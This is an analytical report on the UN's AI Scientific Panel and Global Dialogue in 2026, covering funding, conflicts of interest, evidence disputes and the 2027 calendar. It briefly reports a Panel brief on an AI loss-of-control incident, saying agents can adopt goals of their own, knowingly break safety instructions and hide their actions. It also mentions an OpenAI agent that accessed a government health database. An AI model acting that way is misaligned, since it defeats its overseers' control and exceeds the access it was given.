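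*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that three conditions for losing control of AI had occurred together: an AI system had a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it to do so. The Panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not find the uncertainty reassuring either.

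The brief shows that the Panel can respond to an event within a few months, which neither the IPCC nor the UN's ocean and sustainability assessments could do. It also serves the early-warning role that governments had left out of the founding resolution. The speed had drawbacks, since the Panel issued the brief in an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

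An assessment like this also tests the limits of the Panel's mandate. Governments asked the Panel to synthesise existing research, and a brief about one recent incident is closer to an investigation. It cannot compel companies to hand over records, so it depends on what they choose to disclose. The Panel also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", a term diplomats associate with the Security Council. Russia, which had insisted in June that the Panel stay out of military matters, could object to that wording.

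It is harder to tell how much attention the brief received. The Panel timed it for a week when leaders and journalists were in New York, but no government is known to have made a decision because of it.

### Donors and members with company jobs

The preliminary report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, without whose contributions the Panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". The founding resolution had provided for staff support from existing UN resources, but these were evidently not enough. In June Bengio asked governments for more money so that members could keep meeting in person.

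A week after the Panel published its preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel had named its donors but not the amounts or conditions of their funding, and had published no declarations of members' interests. They stressed that this was not evidence that donors or companies had captured the Panel. Dignum was not an opponent of the idea, having served on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel.

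Oweke points out that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology firms. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists people from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce. The Russian member is a managing director at Sberbank, and several others founded or run smaller companies. People at such firms know things about AI that few academics can learn, which is a good reason to include some of them, but their employers have a direct interest in what the Panel writes.

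For example, the report's short history of open-source AI mentions Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Sberbank's GigaChat, and all three companies employ Panel members. The mentions may be fair, but readers cannot check because the Panel has not disclosed who drafted the passage or whether those members stayed out of it.

Ressa had answered some of these concerns in June. She told the Assembly that members continually update their disclosures of interest, and that the Panel limits who can attend its meetings or see its documents. She also said that members raise any concern about undue influence openly among themselves. These rules should make lobbying harder, but they also keep outsiders from seeing how well the Panel handles its conflicts.

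How serious the gap is depends on which body the Panel is compared with. Tucker and colleagues describe three approaches to handling experts' declarations of interests. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Keeping declarations private would therefore not by itself make the Panel less open than the IPCC. The more important omission is that the Panel has not explained who reviews its members' declarations or when a member must withdraw from a discussion.

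In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), in the British newspaper Byline Times, reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. The brief published four days earlier concerned an incident at OpenAI and was highly critical of how companies train AI agents, so it is hard to argue that donors' interests had made the Panel lenient toward that company. But a conflict of interest can also affect which subjects a panel chooses, and a single brief cannot rule that out.

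### Disputes over evidence and emphasis

Tucker and colleagues also object that the Panel relies on figures from developers and organisations close to them, even though it warns that developers largely design the safety tests for their own systems. For example, the report's box on the cyber capabilities of one Anthropic model cites two of the company's own pages and a post by a partner in its security project, according to flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on a personal blog. Companies may be the only source of information about a model they have not released to the public, but the Panel could still mark such claims as coming from the developer.

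Two of the critics' other complaints are weaker. Tucker and colleagues argue that the report puts advanced AI and catastrophic risk first and gives existing harms too little attention. But five of its eight main evidence sections deal with unequal access, the conditions for useful AI, misinformation or human rights. The criticism fits Bengio's public statements and the September brief better than it fits the report. Tucker and colleagues also fault the Panel for dwelling on the failings of governance instead of building on laws already in force. But the Panel does discuss the EU's incident-reporting rules, and it writes that most of the instruments governments need already exist.

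Their remaining doubt was whether governments can filter the Panel's text. The September press release answers this fairly clearly, stating that the Panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". The members' own governments could still pressure them privately, which no procedure can rule out.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticises the definition of AI at the start of the Panel's report. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as pursuing "human-defined objectives". It dropped those words in 2023, and the EU's AI law later left them out too, but kept the phrase "designed to operate". The Panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither designers nor objectives. Salvaggio fears that governments will copy the definition and lose sight of the companies responsible. He adds that warnings about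 AI's terrifying power are free advertising for its makers.

The definition is poor, and the Panel could easily add the people it leaves out, but they do appear in the rest of the report. The Panel attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions", as Salvaggio acknowledges, and notes that many choices about training data and safeguards "sit inside private firms". At the launch, Bengio told reporters that humans develop the technology and can choose its direction. Anyone drafting a law is also more likely to start from the OECD or EU definition, which lawyers have already tested, than from an introductory paragraph that describes AI only "broadly speaking".

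### Rules that remain unpublished

When the Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February, Britain urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences, and to publish those procedures. In June Britain asked again whether the Panel would publish its methods.

The Panel does not appear to have published procedures or declarations of interest by late September. In July the website hosting the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* had sections for members, a timeline, common questions and resources, but none for either. The report describes the drafting in two short paragraphs. The September press release mentions neither procedures nor declarations.

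The members had a good excuse in July because they had spent nearly all their time on the report. The IPCC also finished its first assessment before adopting its principles. By the time the next report is due, the Panel will have had more than a year to write down the process it has already described aloud to the Assembly. Tucker and colleagues also want it to publish records of its deliberations. Publishing those records could do harm, because members from authoritarian countries would speak less freely if their governments could read what they had said. Publishing the rules and the declarations carries much less risk.

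### The first year against the marks of the IPCC

The first two rows of the table are the test for an outcome like the IPCC's. The other rows list practices that helped governments trust or use the IPCC's reports.

| Mark | The Panel by late September 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Governments adopt its findings as their own | No such text is known | Not met |
| A negotiation starts from its findings | None is known | Not met |
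| Governments ask it for assessments | The EU suggested nine topics; no negotiating body has requested a report | Partly met |
| Outside experts review its drafts | Consultation is planned | Not met |
| It uses standard terms for uncertainty | It lists gaps in evidence but has no scale | Not met |
| It has public rules on procedure and conflicts of interest | Neither appears to be public | Not met |
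| It reports repeatedly | One preliminary report and one brief | On course |

A low score after less than eight months is weak evidence of failure. The IPCC took two years to get from its founding to the opening of treaty talks, and the Panel will not be two years old until February 2028. The Panel could also meet three of the marks it now misses without asking any government.

After one year, it is also too early to tell whether the members will stay united when a finding threatens their own governments. Ressa said that differences between nations had been easier to settle than she expected. So far, the members have mostly described trends and risks in general terms, and the one company whose conduct they examined closely is American. A brief on AI surveillance or on state influence over AI models would be a harder test for members whose governments do either.

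The Panel's next annual report, which the UN has called its first comprehensive one, is due in time for the second Dialogue in May 2027. If the members allow eight weeks for outside review, as the IPCC does for one round, they will need a full draft by about February.

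## The first Global Dialogue and the decisions due in 2027

The Panel presented its preliminary report to the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 July 2026. Yoshua Bengio told delegates that making policy recommendations was "your role to play", according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a transcript of the opening day. Governments made speeches for two days, and the co-chairs published a summary two months later. In 2027 governments are to attempt the harder task of agreeing on common understandings before the Assembly reviews the Panel and the Dialogue.

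### Eight months of preparation

The first co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Both countries have small missions in New York. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* records that Tammsaar used the closing ceremony to thank three staff members who had worked on the meeting for 249 days.

The founding resolution lists seven subjects for the Dialogue. The co-chairs merged them into four themes: the opportunities and wider effects of AI, the gaps between countries in access and capacity, safety and compatible rules, and human rights. They invited governments and other participants to apply to co-chair the discussions on these themes, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*.

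More than half of the written submissions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group (Aneja and Gupta, 2026, *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The co-chairs asked what the Dialogue could add to existing meetings.

Tanner and colleagues report that governments in the consultations ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The common understandings will be agreed by governments alone, so they will probably give capacity-building more space than the consultations as a whole would suggest.

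### Two days of statements

Guterres opened the meeting with four priorities: common safety standards, respect for human rights, help for developing countries, and openness about AI's environmental impact. He also proposed a child safety pledge. Companies that sign it would test any system children can reach, prevent it from making sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to human help.

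The Panel's co-chairs and seven other members then presented the report. Bengio went further than the report, calling the current path "seriously dangerous" and saying that governments and the public needed to wake up. Another member, from China, praised his country's cooperation with the UN for empowering developing countries. He spoke through an interpreter and the transcript is machine-generated, so his exact words are uncertain. But members serve in a personal capacity, and praise for their own governments is out of place in a scientific presentation.

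Governments had questioned Bengio and Ressa in New York in June, but in Geneva the programme moved straight from the Panel's presentation to prepared statements. Each country had three minutes, heads of state and speakers for groups had five, and the microphones switched off automatically at the limit. The list of speakers ran into the second afternoon. López said at the close that she hoped for more time to hear everyone.

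Published attendance figures range from 2,200 to more than 4,200 people. At the closing ceremony, Tammsaar said that more than 4,200 participants had registered, from 1,800 entities and nearly 170 member states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports lower figures from the co-chairs' later summary, which lists more than 3,000 participants, 163 country delegations, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. The simplest explanation for the difference is that some people and delegations registered but did not come. The 1,800 entities probably also include governments and UN agencies, which the count of organisations leaves out.

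The lowest participant count, 2,200, comes from the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance*, an account of a civil society session with the co-chairs on 8 July. The report attributes the number to Tammsaar, who also repeated the figure of 1,800 entities, and it may be a slip for 4,200. The most reliable count of governments is 163 delegations, which means about 30 UN members did not attend. Turnout was still much higher than in February, when 121 governments took part in the vote on the Panel's members.

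### What governments wanted to talk about

The United States took part at a working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. Aneja and Gupta call the United States peripheral, which is fair, but they overstate the point when they also write of its "absence".

The office's director, Michael Kratsios, had already named the Dialogue among forums that "maintain a general atmosphere of fear" in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In June, a State Department official took a slightly softer line, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). The official's position, summarized in the headline, leaves some room for agreement on specific harms.

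Other governments disagreed over human rights. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, compares the statements from Geneva. The G77 and China, Türkiye, and Japan did not mention human rights, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law.

Leaving a subject out of a short speech is only weak evidence of opposing it. Uruguay spoke for the G77 in February and raised human rights in its own name in July, so the bloc's silence does not bind its members. Japan's omission also shows that rich and poor countries are not neatly divided. The scholars think access to AI is most likely to produce commitments, because it came up repeatedly and fits the UN's work on development. They found very little in the statements about which forum should deal with threats to peace and security.

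### What the co-chairs wrote in their summary

The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September. In it they describe four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI could do a great deal for development, provided that governments weigh the risks and build countries' capacity as well as their access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data, skills and institutions determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
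- Human rights, and in particular the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to connect existing efforts.

Because no government had to approve the wording of their summary, the co-chairs could describe convergence on human rights even though the largest bloc, the G77 and China, had not mentioned the subject in its speech. In a negotiated text, the bloc would have to accept the same sentence. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* notes that the lack of negotiation reduces the summary's political weight.

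The co-chairs also acknowledge that views differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. "Institutional forms" covers the choice between a new organisation, a treaty and looser coordination of existing bodies. Governments would have to settle much of this before starting a serious negotiation.

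The meeting also had some practical results. The co-chairs set up an online hub where governments and organisations can list AI projects and look for partners. UN officials launched an expanded directory of the UN's own work on AI. A UNESCO official said that it covered 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN entities, but that only 87 of them involved more than one entity. Governments could ask for better coordination of this training without first agreeing on any rules for AI.

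### How participants judged the meeting

Tanner and colleagues summarise a July discussion among policy specialists, who were broadly positive about the meeting. More than one saw it as the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and could not see what would come next.

Civil society groups were less satisfied with their part in it. At the session on 8 July, several organisations said they had been given no chance to engage, and participants described some consultations as "more monologue than dialogue". They also wanted to know how the organisers used written contributions. López acknowledged that Indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups had been missing, partly because of language barriers.

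Some of these complaints would be easy to address. In a joint report summarised by CADE, civil society coalitions ask the organisers to confirm speakers at least two weeks ahead, help people from the global South get visas, and find another way to hear from those who cannot speak at the meeting.

Aneja and Gupta's more basic objection is that researchers and campaigners had already documented most of the harms delegates discussed, and that the Dialogue has no authority to make anyone act on them. Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, likewise writes that a road map for dealing with the risks already exists. Aneja and Gupta want mandatory disclosure and enforceable limits on what companies and governments may do. The Dialogue cannot impose either, but it could develop some of the tools they suggest, such as standards for buying AI, which governments could adopt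 without waiting for a global agreement.

PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) calls for the UN to oversee how companies produce the most advanced AI. The article compares the present with 1953, when an agency to inspect nuclear material seemed politically impossible because Washington and Moscow held most of the technology. Four years later, the International Atomic Energy Agency was operating. The comparison usefully shows that rivals can change their minds. But the agency began only after both powers had decided they wanted to see what the other was doing, and the United States has so far rejected any such role for the UN in AI.

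### The calendar up to the review

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2026 | The Assembly's president appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea as co-chairs |
| 1 January 2027 | A new Secretary-General takes office |
| By early May 2027 | The Panel's next annual report is due |
| 3–4 May 2027 | The second Dialogue meets in New York, next to a UN forum on science and technology |
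| September 2027 | Governments review the Global Digital Compact and may decide whether both bodies continue |

Tanner and colleagues place the review in May, together with the Dialogue. The Center on International Cooperation places it in September, which fits Global Partners Digital's statement that the review falls in the General Assembly's 82nd session. That session opens in September 2027.

The new co-chairs have 199 days between their appointment and the meeting, 50 fewer than the first co-chairs, from Estonia and El Salvador, and the added task of running the consultations on common understandings. Some of the staff will also be new to the job, because the UN's digital office is taking over from the ITU and UNESCO as coordinator of the Dialogue's secretariat.

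Some participants in the July discussion believed the Dialogue had a mandate to meet only once more, although the resolution sets no end date. Amandeep Singh Gill, who heads the digital office, told delegates in Geneva that the Dialogue "cannot be just one or two iterations".

### How governments would agree on common understandings

The resolution asks the co-chairs to hold "intergovernmental consultations" on priority areas for governing AI, with the results going to the September review. It does not specify how many meetings to hold, how long the text should be or who adopts it. The co-chairs will probably work as the diplomats who negotiated the resolution did in 2025, collecting governments' views, circulating a draft and revising it until the objections stop. They could start before the May meeting and continue over the summer.

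The role of the Panel's work is uncertain. According to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, López told reporters that the co-chairs' summary and the Panel's report would be the basis for the common understandings. She attributed this to the resolution, but the resolution does not require the co-chairs to use the Panel's reports. If the new co-chairs share her view, they can build the draft around the Panel's findings, but a government that dislikes a finding can reply that they are not obliged to use it.

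The resolution also does not define "agree". Diplomats would normally take it to mean that no government objects, which would let a single state hold up the text. The co-chairs would then have several options:

- They could cut the disputed passage and keep the rest. This is the usual solution, and it tends to leave general statements that everyone has accepted before.
- They could publish the text in their own names. It would then have little more weight than the summary from Geneva.
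- Supporters could put the text to the Assembly as a draft resolution and win a vote, as they did over the Panel's members.
- A smaller group of governments could sign it and invite others to join.

One state can therefore stop governments from calling a text a common understanding, but a majority can still adopt the text. The United States would probably vote against it. In September Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

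### What governments might accept

*The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the Center on International Cooperation's article on the summary, argues that the UN's openness to every country makes its work legitimate but also makes agreement harder. It predicts that the second Dialogue will have to go further than the first and warns that countries may settle for the little they can all accept.

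Protecting children looks like the easiest subject to agree on. It came up repeatedly in Geneva, and Tammsaar said governments could put aside ideological differences over it. G7 leaders called in June for coordinated measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Such abuse is also one of the "real-world harms" on which American officials might cooperate. The Panel has supplied evidence too, estimating that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images manipulated to make such material.

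An agreement on children would be worthwhile, but it would be weak evidence of the Panel's influence, because the G7 took its position two weeks before the Panel published its report.

In Geneva, Costa Rica suggested a more technical goal of "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) explains that governments would share basic terms, comparable categories of risk, common documents and compatible ways of reporting incidents. A company could then show that it complied with several countries' rules without repeating every test. Governments could accept this without agreeing on how strict the rules should be. But shared incident reporting may be difficult, since governments removed it from the Dialogue's list of topics in 2025.

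Chatham House, a British think tank, wants the UN to connect smaller coalitions of governments, companies and researchers, each working on a subject such as shared computing power or detecting deepfakes. It compares this "Dialogue of Dialogues" to the IPCC, the World Health Organization and the UN's aviation agency. The proposal more closely resembles the IGF, where volunteer coalitions work between annual meetings. Such coalitions could still be useful, but governments would do the important work outside the Dialogue.

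Participants in the civil society session wanted governments to sign up to a short list of prohibited uses of AI within a year. A ban on AI-generated child abuse material could attract many signatures. The participants' concerns about biometric surveillance and the use of AI for lethal force would meet far more resistance, and the Dialogue's mandate covers only civilian AI.

Developing countries will also look for money and training. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. The Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, said in July that she expected governments to set it up before the second Dialogue, but she could not say how much money it would have. If this fund stays as empty as the two earlier solidarity funds did, governments that came to Geneva mainly for help building capacity will have less reason to keep sending ministers.

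### A new Secretary-General and a smaller budget

Guterres's second term ends on 31 December 2026. He convened the experts who proposed the two bodies, chose the Panel's members and promoted the Dialogue in person. His successor cannot abolish either body, because the Assembly created them, but Chatham House warns that a new leader could give them lower priority. That could mean fewer staff, less help with fundraising, or a late start to the 2028 search for new Panel members.

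On 23 November Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The September review is the most obvious place for governments to respond before his deadline.

A complete framework by then is very unlikely. Governments needed eight months just to agree on the resolution that founded the AI bodies, and the US government has said it does not want independent oversight. Guterres made the call less than six weeks before leaving office, so someone else will have to press governments for an answer. They could more realistically decide in September 2027 to start negotiating, which would still be a large step.

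Interest in AI is growing. It came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. That week the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, and Australia disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The United States and China also made a narrow agreement on AI incidents. Specialists had doubted in July that the Assembly would achieve much without such cooperation. But the agreement also shows that the two countries can deal with the most sensitive matters without the UN.

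Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) listed lack of funding first among the challenges facing the two bodies, and the UN's 2026 budget was cut deeply a few months later. Even with an approved budget, the UN can run short of cash because it depends on governments to pay their shares on time. The United States owes the largest share, 22 percent, so a late or missing American payment can halt work that the Assembly has already approved.

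The Dialogue can meet on very little money, but consultations need interpreters for official meetings and staff to prepare drafts. Consultations also suit governments with large missions in New York. In 2026 the co-chairs held regional meetings and looked for money to help delegates travel to Geneva. If the co-chairs cannot do the same in 2027, the common understandings will depend more on the countries that can afford to send experts.

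### Signs to watch for in 2027

Some signs will be visible before governments reach the September review.

| What to watch | Would point to an IGF-like future | Would point to a negotiating body |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations in early 2027 | The co-chairs gather views and circulate no draft | Governments bargain over a draft |
| The May meeting | Ministers read statements and announce voluntary projects | Governments use part of the meeting to settle disputed points |
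| Common understandings | They repeat the Compact, or the co-chairs issue them in their own names | Governments agree on who will do what, and by when |
| The Panel's next report | Delegates welcome it and move on | Governments use its findings in their draft |
| The United States and China | They keep their agreement on incidents to themselves | They bring it to the Dialogue and invite others to join |
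| The September review | The Assembly keeps the yearly meeting as it is | The Assembly asks the Dialogue to prepare or conduct negotiations |

The September decision deserves the most weight. Bargaining over a draft in the spring would be encouraging, but governments can bargain for years without result, as they did over enhanced cooperation on internet policy. Even if the consultations failed, the Assembly could still open negotiations if enough governments concluded that a two-day meeting was the wrong place to hold them. The Assembly might then give the task to a new committee and leave the Dialogue as a forum for discussion.
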